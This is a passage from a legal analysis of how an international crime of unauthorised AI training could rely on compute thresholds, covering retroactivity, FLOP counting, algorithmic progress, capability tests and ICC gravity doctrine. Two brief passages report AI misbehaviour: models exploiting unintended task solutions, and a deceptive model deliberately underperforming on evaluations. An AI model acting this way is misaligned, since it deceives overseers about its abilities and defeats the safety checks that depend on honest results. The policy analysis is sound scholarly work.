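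American judges would probably accept "a security risk" as a general principle. *Touby* left open whether criminal law requires specific guidance. If it does, judges would have more difficulty accepting the phrase, because the draft lists no facts that the Director-General must consider.

### A training run interrupted by a lower limit

Suppose the Rome Statute made it a crime to knowingly conduct a training run above the threshold in force under the MIRI draft agreement, initially 10^24 FLOP. A research director authorises a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and obtains the written approval that the agreement requires from American and Chinese inspectors. After the run has used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General cuts the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP with immediate effect.

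The timing could be very tight. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,600 H100 chips would reach the point of the cut after about four and a half days and finish just over two days later.

The director is not liable for the work done before the cut. The run had already exceeded the new threshold by 10^23 FLOP when the cut took effect, but every operation up to then was lawful when it took place. Article 22(1) prevents the Court from treating that work as a crime afterwards, even though the Director-General now considers a run of that size dangerous.

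**Continuing after the cut.** Suppose the inspectors tell the director about the lower threshold the same morning and withdraw their approval, but she lets the run finish. She should be liable for continuing. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a whole computational process, so the run exceeds the threshold from the first operation after the cut. She would be punished for continuing a run she knew had become unlawful, and she could have avoided punishment by stopping it.

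Her lawyers would argue that only the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the new threshold, should count, because counting the earlier work indirectly punishes her for something lawful. This argument would probably fail under the order of interpretation in the Katanga judgment, because the definition treats the run as one process. Another clause of Article IV also supports counting the total, since it requires a state that discovers a run above the threshold to halt it. The defence would have a better chance under Judge Van den Wyngaert's approach, because the text has no express rule for counting a run that began under an older limit.

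The result should be different if nobody told her about the new threshold. Ignorance of it might be a mistake of law, which is generally no excuse under the Statute. But she could not have foreseen liability under an unpublished limit, even with legal advice, and Article 21(3) would give judges a reason to acquit her for that period. If the announcement was public but the inspectors left their approval in place, the case would be harder to decide. The draft does not settle whether a new threshold cancels an earlier approval, and she could reasonably have relied on a document that the agreement required her to obtain.

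Suppose the Executive Council does not approve the cut, and the threshold returns to 10^24 after thirty days, while the director is still awaiting trial. The Court should acquit her even for continuing while the cut was in force, because Article 24(2) gives her the benefit of the restored threshold.

The European Court treated the text to which a crime refers as part of the definition of the offence. On that reasoning, a technical figure in the text must count as part of the crime whether that helps the prosecutor or the accused. This answers the prosecutor's likely reply that the law itself never changed, only the figure.

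The prosecutor's better argument is that a temporary rule expires because its time has run out, not because anyone has judged the conduct harmless. For this reason, breaches of a temporary law remain punishable under German criminal law after the law ends. Article 24(2) contains no such exception, so the argument should fail unless states write one into the new crime. *Touby* does not help here, because the authorities later listed Euphoria permanently. Without an exception, an emergency limit would deter little, since a developer could ignore it and hope that one member of the Council would refuse to extend it.

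Suppose instead that the Council approves the cut, then raises the threshold to 10^24 while the director's appeal is pending. She should go free in this case too. If the Council raises it only to 8 × 10^23, her conviction can stand because her run also exceeds the new threshold.

Some changes are harder to compare because they help the accused in one way and hurt them in another. The new Armenian offence was broader than the old one in one respect and narrower in another. The European Court advised judges to apply each version to the actual facts instead of comparing the definitions in general. For example, the Council might raise the threshold to 10^24 FLOP but begin to count later adjustments to the model. If the director had used a further 2 × 10^23 FLOP on such adjustments, her total under the new rule would be 1.1 × 10^24, so the higher threshold would not help her.

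### Safeguards for a changing limit

A changing limit would be easiest to defend if the article that creates the crime contained the following safeguards.

- The technical body should publish every version of the limit in one official place, with its counting rules and the exact time at which it takes effect. It should also notify everyone who holds an approval that the change affects. No version should have criminal effect before publication.
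- Criminal liability should begin only after a notice period. For urgent changes, this period has to fit the thirty-day limit, since a notice period of thirty days would end just as the change lapsed. The simplest answer is to let an urgent change bind states at once but give it no criminal effect until the Executive Council has approved it and developers have had time to react.
- Work done under an older limit should not count towards a new one. On this rule, the director in the example could finish her run, because the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be below the new threshold. If the technical body needed to stop her, it could use a written order, as in the scheme suggested for restricted research. The MIRI draft already allows orders to pause a run, but only when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, so states would have to add a lower limit as a further ground.
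- The article should prohibit the conduct itself and set a minimum below which the limit cannot fall. It should list the evidence that the technical body must consider, such as tests showing that a new method gives smaller runs the abilities of larger ones. It should also bar the Director-General from renewing a lapsed change alone. Changes to the categories of restricted research should have no criminal effect until states have approved them by the procedure for amending the crime.
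- The accused should be able to argue at trial that the technical body had no sufficient reason for the change or ignored the required procedure. Review in advance may be too slow, as the request for European advice held up the Armenian proceedings by about ten months. The judges would need the technical body's written reasons, even if these relied on secret intelligence from a member state. If that state refused to let the judges and the defence see enough to test the reasons, the Court should not convict on the basis of the new limit.

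## Whether technical thresholds identify dangerous AI development

A developer can have full notice of a limit and still go to prison for harmless work if the limit does not separate dangerous training from harmless training. Publishing each version of a changing limit and allowing a notice period before it takes effect would make the limit fairer, but neither step shows that a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP is a good indicator of danger.

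### Why compute suits a criminal rule

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because developers can calculate it before they do anything unlawful. For most language models, a good estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A company planning a model with 20 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens would get 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), just under the main limit in the MIRI draft agreement. Adding 5% more data would take the training run over that limit.

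Investigators can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. They add that companies have good commercial reasons to estimate compute carefully, and that a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A prosecutor could therefore get evidence from someone other than the accused.

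Scher and colleagues chose to limit training by compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's test scores before training. They would prefer to set limits based on what the finished system can do.

The two ways of counting can give different totals. Chips rarely run at their rated speed, so a count based on chips and hours can overstate the computation done. Heim and Koessler accept that no standard method exists, but they think the details hardly matter because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a duty to notify a regulator. But if a criminal threshold were set at 10^24 FLOP, the choice of method could decide whether a defendant had crossed it, since the same run might come to 9 × 10^23 FLOP on one method and 1.3 × 10^24 on the other.

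### The numbers in two draft treaties

The figure of 10^24 FLOP appears in both of the draft treaties that come closest to a ban. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft best guesses and give these reasons for the limits on training, further training and unmonitored runs:

- **10^24 FLOP** is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters expect systems of this size to be safe with current algorithms, and wanted some margin for better ones.
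- **10^23 FLOP** deals with large models that companies have already released to the public. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can stop people from modifying them heavily.
- **10^22 FLOP** is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models of this size have so far seemed innocuous, and watching runs above this level would show whether algorithms were improving despite the research ban.

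The precedent cited for a technical threshold is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments about the meaning of words. But FLOP measure only the computation used to make a system, whereas kilotons measure the explosion itself.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also starts its ban at 10^24 FLOP. It goes further than the MIRI draft by requiring states to prohibit possessing and using such systems as well as developing them. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. States would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti and Wasil call "imperfect proxies".

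Scholefield and colleagues list other proposals that would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of this variation reflects differences in what the proposals would require above their thresholds, but the range also suggests that nobody has found a natural boundary.

The two drafts also count computing operations differently. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Under a literal reading of that definition, a run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in modern training, would contain no FLOP. Judges who followed the Katanga approach might reject that result as absurd, but a drafter should not rely on them to do so, because Article 22(2) gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

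Scher and colleagues close this gap by taking the higher of two totals, the operations in the format used or their equivalent in 16-bit operations. They do not give the conversion, but their measure of chip capacity multiplies operations by the length of the numbers. On that basis:

- A run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations equals 1.2 × 10^24 16-bit operations, so it breaks the limit.
- A run of 1.2 × 10^24 8-bit operations equals only 6 × 10^23 16-bit operations, but the simple total still breaks the limit.

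A developer could not get under the limit by changing the format. The MIRI rule is the better of the two for criminal law, although the conversion should be in the text.

### The numbers in existing laws

The laws in force use higher thresholds and attach milder consequences to them. Heim and Koessler explain that when a model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The company can avoid the systemic-risk label by showing that the model poses no such risk.

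The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler object to the mention of hardware because cheaper computing lets more people carry out a training run of a given size but does not make the resulting model more dangerous.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. The compute threshold is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it, though the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations. New York's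 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Text | Limit | What it triggers | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (proposal) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training; 10^22 for monitoring | Prohibition; above the lowest figure, reporting and approval | The agreement's technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China |
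| Miotti draft (proposal) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^21 for regulation | Prohibition, including possession and use; safeguards above the lower figure | States at a yearly conference, and later an agency |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test and report | European Commission |
| California (in force) | 10^26 operations | Publication and incident reports | State legislature |

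The laws also have to specify which operations count toward the threshold. A recital to the EU Act counts the compute for the main training phase, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law also counts the compute for a developer's later changes to a model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main phase, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and companies repeat it many times, though they mention one model for which it added 14% and a small robotics model for which it added about 200%.

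The same amount of training compute can also indicate different levels of risk in different fields. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for companies to report a model at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, and there is little evidence on how the tools' abilities grow with size.

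None of these enacted rules prohibits a training run merely because it exceeds the figure.

### How a fixed number ages

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g every year, a compute limit meant to hold ability constant must fall from L to L ÷ g^t after t years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that Ho's paper covered 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on the main training phase. For models from 2023 to 2025, with later training phases included, the post gives 16 to 60.

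*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

The table applies the formula to the limit of 10^24 FLOP. The rate of 6 is an illustrative middle value.

| Yearly factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
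| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.7 years |

The last column shows how long a limit's margin might last. Suppose, for example, that dangerous systems currently need 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A developer could build one within the limit after about four years at a rate of 3, but after only 20 months at a rate of 16.

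At the higher rate, a state could not keep the limit matched to ability and still call the offence large-scale training. After three years, the limit would be 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip would reach in about nine days. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities would reach it in a little over four hours. At a rate of 3, those 16 chips would need almost four weeks to reach the corresponding limit.

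The two draft treaties illustrate the problem because they set the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years apart, in November 2023 and November 2025. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a run of that size in 2025 could produce what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023. If it improved sixteenfold each year, the 2023 equivalent was about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The highest estimates may be too high, because newer models may have seen some of the test questions during training or may use more compute when answering them, and either would exaggerate the improvement in training. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which should slow the rate of improvement if the restrictions worked. The limit also might not have to fall as fast as the formula suggests. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as setting only the maximum rate at which it should fall, because societies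 may get better at defending themselves and regulators may learn that some systems are less dangerous than they feared.

An average rate of algorithmic progress, however, can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. A compute limit that states reviewed once a year could therefore be badly out of date within months of a review.

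Hardware also becomes cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which warns that AI systems might speed up research into algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves at the lower rate of 3 times a year, the cost of training a system of given ability would fall by a factor of about 3.9 a year, or nearly 60 over three years. The number of people able to do the prohibited work would therefore grow quickly even if the technical limit kept pace with these improvements.

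### Distillation, split runs and compute spent in use

A count of training compute can also miss work that makes a system more capable. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to obtain comparable abilities with much less compute, possibly below the legal limit. The EU recital would count the operations used to generate the outputs, but apparently not those used to train the stronger model. If a criminal statute counted the stronger model's training as well, a small company could exceed the limit by training on the outputs of a commercial product whose training total it had no way of knowing.

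Developers might also divide their work. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different places. It is less clear about work divided over time. The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to "any post-training run", so a developer could carry out ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^23, without any single run exceeding the limit. A prosecutor could argue that the ten rounds were one process, and internal plans might prove it. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had decided on each round only after seeing the results of the last. Drafters could avoid the dispute by applying the limit to the total further training that one developer gives to one model.

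The hardest case for a training limit is compute used after training. A model may answer better if it works through a problem in many steps, or produces several answers and chooses the best. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. But a model similar to GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times the usual amount.

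*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if the threshold included inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training, whether a model exceeded it would depend on how somebody used the model. A developer could finish a lawful training run in March and have a customer push the total over the limit in June. To convict the developer, a court would need evidence of what the developer knew about the customer's plans. Making it a separate offence to operate a system above a stated level would be simpler, but authorities would then have to monitor everyday use. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training partly because controls on use would be more invasive, and they accept that techniques that make much better use of inference compute could undermine their agreement.

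### Capability scores that depend on the test

If compute is a poor measure of ability, the obvious alternative is to test ability directly, but the result can depend heavily on how the test is run.

Heim and Koessler note that it is unclear which prompting techniques a test should allow, and that results can differ significantly depending on the stage at which testers examine a model. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training phase can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would.

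A statute might prohibit systems that score above 80% on a named test. If a model scored 65% with the tester's standard software and 90% with software that helped it keep track of its earlier steps, its legality would depend on which software was used. If the statute did not specify the software, the accused would claim the lower score under Article 22(2). If it specified the standard software, anyone could have the model score below the limit on the official test and then connect it to better software.

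Cheating also complicates capability limits. Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially those trained to reason step by step, tend to exploit unintended solutions to their tasks. Anyone drafting a capability limit would have to decide in advance how to score such attempts. Counting them as failures lowers a system's score even though evading instructions may itself be a sign of danger, while counting them as successes credits the system with tasks it may not be able to do.

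Combining many benchmarks might produce a steadier measure. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0% and 100%, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60, and GPT-5's, at its high setting, is 2.65.

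This approach is useful for following trends, but it would make a poor element of a crime. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a model's score can change when researchers add results for other models. An engineer might train a system that scored 2.6 against a limit of 2.7, and learn a year later that its score had been revised to 2.75. A single scale also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A system might therefore stay below a general limit while being exceptionally good at one dangerous task.

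Test results for more specific dangers are hard to interpret too. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. On that view, test results would support an acquittal more often than a conviction.

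An acquittal based on a model's evaluation results would be doubtful if someone had manipulated the evaluation. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose favourable evaluations, and that a company could deliberately make its model underperform or a deceptive model could do so itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

### Hooker's criticism and the defence of a first filter

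*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that fixed compute thresholds are short-sighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker finds no clear justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower threshold. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and better data and training methods can replace compute.

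Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B similarly beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters. These examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they first appear, because they compare the size of the models rather than the compute used to train them. Training a small model can take a great deal of compute if its developers use enough data.

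Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with how well a model predicts data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk, but each of these links is imperfect. However, compute is easy to measure early, and a developer using a given method cannot reduce it without making the model less capable. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models a regulator should examine. Tests and risk assessments would then determine most of the precautions.

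Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends the filter, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* disagrees and adds that a threshold gives companies another reason to find methods that need less compute. Criminal penalties would strengthen that incentive.

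Later work has strengthened Hooker's case on one point. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought improvements after the main training phase were unlikely to lift a model past much larger ones. The growing use of compute after training makes that less certain. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed this first among the ways a model's risk can change without more training compute. This does not refute the argument for a filter, because regulators have other ways to examine models the filter misses, but it makes a fixed compute threshold less suitable as the only test.

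Hooker suggests replacing fixed numbers with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. That might work for regulation, but in criminal law a percentile would create a serious problem of legality. If the law prohibited the largest 5% of the year's models, a developer who finished in February could not know until December whether the work had been a crime, because that would depend on what competitors did in the meantime. The law could use the previous year's models to fix a number in advance, but if training runs grew overall, the limit would rise and allow more dangerous systems.

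### Whether a filter can define guilt

A threshold used only as a filter can be wrong often, because being caught by it has small consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration because the worst result is usually some unnecessary paperwork. Rules that prevent companies from deploying certain models in certain ways would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials could adapt over time, and rules that carry prison sentences would need even more care.

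Heim and Koessler mention criminal law only once, saying that it "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". They are discussing laws that apply after harm has occurred, such as the liability of someone whose system injures people. A ban on training would apply earlier, so the remark does not settle whether such a ban should use compute thresholds. Their general reasoning is more relevant. They say that crude measures should be paired with less costly and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does the reverse, because it attaches a complete prohibition to a threshold ten times lower than the EU's.

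Scher and colleagues would answer that setting a limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low, because it might lead to everyone's death rather than the loss of some useful models. This is a strong argument for a cautious prohibition if one accepts their view of the danger, but it does not show that a particular engineer who exceeded the limit did anything dangerous.

The law sometimes punishes people for exceeding a numerical limit without proof of danger. A driver who breaks a speed limit is guilty even if the road was empty. The offence is fair because the driver can read the sign and slow down, and a conviction doesn't imply that the driver endangered anyone. An AI offence could work similarly if it punished people for knowingly exceeding a limit without permission. The limit would determine who needed permission, and an authority could approve harmless projects after examining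 them.

On this approach, a company that secretly trained a protein model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could be guilty of evading the authority without the court finding that it had tried to build a dangerous system. Article 22(2) would cause little difficulty if the text set out the rule for counting FLOP. The description of the crime would have to match what the prosecutor had proved, which would be "unauthorised large-scale training" rather than "endangering humanity".

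Compute could also serve as evidence under a general definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk even where the law contains no formal threshold. Judges could then give the size of a training run less weight as methods improved, without waiting for states to amend a threshold.

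An offence of unauthorised training would not cover a developer who built a dangerous system just under the limit. Lowering the limit might catch the next such developer but would also require approval for many more harmless projects. To convict the first developer, a prosecutor would need a crime defined by the danger of the work and would have to prove that danger with the tests available at the time.

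## Which cases the gravity requirements would exclude

A compute limit would also criminalize people who exceeded it slightly and harmed nobody. Supporters of a broad definition can reply that the International Criminal Court hears only grave cases, so these people would never be tried there. The Rome Statute has two kinds of gravity requirement, and whether this reply works depends on which kind they mean.

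### Gravity in the definition and gravity as a rule on admissibility

The gravity requirement in Article 8 bis limits the crime of aggression to acts that are manifest violations of the United Nations Charter by their "character, gravity and scale". According to crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*, this leaves only the most serious forms of illegal force between states. If a border patrol crosses a frontier and fires a few shots, the state may have broken the Charter, but its leaders have probably not committed a crime under the Statute.

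When states adopted the definition in 2010, they agreed that none of the three factors alone could make a violation manifest. Under the Elements of Crimes, the prosecutor must prove that the leader knew the facts that made the violation manifest, but not that the leader thought it was manifest.

The other kind of gravity requirement, in Article 17(1)(d), applies to every crime in the Statute. Judges must declare a case inadmissible if it is "not of sufficient gravity to justify further action by the Court".

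Under Article 53, the Prosecutor must consider the same question earlier, when deciding whether to investigate and later whether to prosecute. The Prosecutor may also decline to act because proceeding would not serve the interests of justice, after weighing the gravity of the crime, the interests of victims and, once there is a suspect, that person's role. A state or the Security Council can ask judges to review a refusal if it referred the situation to the Court. The judges can normally only ask the Prosecutor to reconsider, but if they choose to review a refusal based solely on the interests of justice, the refusal stands only if they confirm it.

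| | Gravity in the definition | Gravity as a rule on admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The "manifest" violation in Article 8 bis | Article 17(1)(d) |
| Who decides | The trial judges, in their verdict | The Prosecutor first, then judges, usually before the trial |
| On what basis | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Largely the Prosecutor's allegations |
| Benefit of ambiguity under Article 22(2) | Yes | Article 22(2) does not mention admissibility |
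| If the case is not grave enough | The accused did not commit the crime | The Court does not hear the case, but the conduct is still a crime |

### The guidance on war crimes in Article 8(1)

Article 8(1) gives the Court jurisdiction over war crimes, "in particular" those committed as part of a plan or policy or a large-scale series of such crimes. The words "in particular" make this guidance rather than a gravity requirement, so the Court still has jurisdiction over the war crime of a soldier who kills one prisoner on impulse.

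The attack on civilians in Article 7 is an element of crimes against humanity, so judges must acquit the accused of that crime if the prosecutor does not prove the attack. But if an AI crime copied the wording of Article 8(1), for example by giving the Court jurisdiction over unauthorised training "in particular when part of a large-scale programme", a single small breach would still be a crime.

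### The Appeals Chamber's rejection of a demanding test in 2006

In the Court's early years, some of its judges tried to turn Article 17(1)(d) into a demanding test. The Prosecutor had asked for warrants against Thomas Lubanga and Bosco Ntaganda, leaders of an armed group in the Ituri district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In February 2006, a Pre-Trial Chamber held that a case was grave enough only if it met these conditions:

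1. The conduct was systematic or large-scale, and the judges had given due weight to the "social alarm" it caused in the international community.
2. The suspect was one of the most senior leaders.
3. The suspect's own role, and the role of the suspect's organisation in the overall crimes, were important enough.

The judges thought the Court would deter the most crime by concentrating on people with the power to stop it. They refused the warrant for Ntaganda because he did not control his group's policy or have authority to negotiate peace agreements, and because the group operated only in Ituri.

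The Appeals Chamber reversed this decision on 13 July 2006 (ICC, 2006). It held that always requiring systematic or large-scale conduct would make Article 8(1) pointless, because its drafters had deliberately left room for isolated war crimes. It rejected social alarm as a criterion because the Statute never mentions it and it depends on people's reactions rather than the objective seriousness of the crime.

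The appeal judges also doubted the argument about deterrence. If only senior leaders could face trial, everyone below them would know they were safe, and leaders might hide their part in decisions. The Statute has a rule for people who commit crimes on a superior's orders, which would hardly be necessary if the Court tried only those who give the orders.

The judges did not say what the correct test was, because they had heard only from the Prosecutor. Ntaganda later stood trial on much wider charges, and in 2019 the Court sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

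### Abu Garda and the flotilla case

In February 2010, in a case with relatively few victims, another Pre-Trial Chamber held that gravity depends on the nature, manner and impact of the crimes as well as the number of victims. The prosecutor had accused Bahar Idriss Abu Garda, a Sudanese rebel leader, over a 2007 attack on an African Union peacekeeping base at Haskanita in Darfur, in which the attackers killed twelve peacekeepers and pillaged the base. Just Security attributes the decision to prosecute this attack to the significance of the target and the effect on peacekeeping operations. The judges still refused to send Abu Garda to trial, because the evidence did not sufficiently connect him to the attack.

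The Prosecutor and the judges later applied these factors to the same events and disagreed. On 31 May 2010, Israeli forces boarded a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza, and ten people on the *Mavi Marmara* died. Comoros, a member of the Court and the ship's flag state, referred the incident to the Prosecutor. On 6 November 2014, she refused to open an investigation. She accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe soldiers had committed war crimes, but thought any case would be too limited in scale. Just Security reports that she found no qualitative factors to make up for this.

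In July 2015, two of three pre-trial judges asked the Prosecutor to reconsider. They pointed to the ten deaths, more than 50 injuries and possibly hundreds of cases of mistreatment, and noted that the Haskanita attack had caused fewer casualties. *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Péter Kovács* (2015) disagreed, arguing that the judges should only check whether the Prosecutor had abused her discretion.

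She refused again in 2017. In September 2019, the Appeals Chamber held that she had to accept the judges' interpretation of the law, but that the final decision was hers. She refused for a third time that December, and the judges did not pursue the matter. The dispute lasted more than six years from the referral, and the Court never examined the soldiers' conduct at trial.

### The Al Hassan judgment of 2020

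The fullest ruling on Article 17(1)(d) concerns Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, who worked for the Islamic Police in Timbuktu while armed groups controlled the city in 2012 and early 2013. The charges included torture, rape and forced marriage. He argued that he was only a minor police administrator and that the case was not grave enough.

In *The Prosecutor v. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud* (2020), the ICC Appeals Chamber unanimously rejected Al Hassan's gravity challenge. It held that the crimes in the Statute are in principle grave enough for the Court. Article 17(1)(d) therefore excludes only "rather unusual cases", in which the conduct technically meets the definition of a crime but is of marginal gravity. It does not require judges to choose the most serious cases.

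Four other points in the judgment would matter for an AI crime:

- **No factor is decisive.** Judges consider the number of victims together with the nature, scale and manner of the crimes, their impact, the suspect's role and any discriminatory motive. They may also draw on factors used in sentencing, such as the extent of the damage and the degree of intent.
- **A lesser role does not automatically exclude a case.** The Statute punishes people who help with a crime without being essential to it. If their cases were always too minor, those rules would have no purpose.
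- **The case includes more than the suspect's own acts.** It also covers incidents for which the prosecutor holds the suspect responsible.
- **The same facts can count twice.** The prosecutor had to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians to establish crimes against humanity, and judges could consider the attack again when assessing gravity.

Whether the elements of a crime can also count towards its gravity is disputed. Longobardo argues that only other facts should count. If the crime were training a system above 10^24 FLOP, a prosecutor could not, on his view, rely on the mere fact that the run exceeded the limit. The size of the excess could still count, because the prosecutor would not need to prove it for a conviction. His approach is better for an offence defined by a numerical limit, because otherwise every breach would itself be proof of gravity.

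The Court convicted Al Hassan of some of the charges in 2024 and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### How the Prosecutor selects cases

Most people who commit crimes under the Statute never reach the judges, because the Prosecutor does not select their cases. The Prosecutor's 2016 policy on case selection uses four main factors to assess gravity:

- **Scale** covers the number of victims, the extent of the damage, and how long and over how wide an area the crimes took place.
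- **Nature** means the kind of crime, such as killing or rape.
- **Manner** covers how the perpetrators acted, including planning, cruelty and abuse of power.
- **Impact** covers the effect on victims and their communities, including fear and social, economic or environmental damage.

The policy also considers how responsible each suspect is, and allows the Prosecutor to apply a stricter test than Article 17(1)(d) requires. The War Crimes Research Office (2008) had already said that focusing on senior leaders is prudent policy but that the Statute does not require it. A Prosecutor can therefore decline to pursue a case that the judges would have accepted, and a later Prosecutor can take a different view.

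The factors mainly concern harm that people have already suffered. According to *Gravity of international crimes* (2008), an earlier Prosecutor promised to consider "longer term social, economic, and environmental damage". That counts damage over a longer period, but it still assumes that the crime has caused damage.

Two policies from December 2025 do not change this much. ASIL reports that the policy on cyber-enabled crimes, issued on 3 December, applies the existing Statute to conduct in cyberspace. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2025) launched its policy on environmental damage the next day. Neither policy could make it a crime merely to create a risk, because a policy cannot add to the Statute.

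In *OTP Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, a working group of the ICC Bar Association commented on the Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025). The group was concerned that a passage on gravity seemed to suggest the Prosecutor would pursue cyber-enabled acts only as part of larger criminal campaigns. It wanted the final text to confirm that an AI-facilitated act, such as autonomous targeting, can be grave enough by itself. The 2006 judgment supports the group on war crimes, because under it an isolated war crime can be grave enough. But if a Prosecutor did look for a wider campaign, almost no case of AI training would meet the gravity requirement, because a training run is usually a single project.

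### Three invented cases

Suppose the Statute made it a crime to knowingly train an AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP without authorisation. The Court has jurisdiction in each of the following invented cases.

| | Student team | Company | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | The company's run |
| Conduct | Saw the total pass the limit, let the run finish and reported it the next day | Hid its chips from inspectors and falsified its records | Wrote part of the training code |
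| What happened to the model | The students deleted it | The company kept it and made several copies | The engineer had no control over it |
| Known harm | None | None | None |

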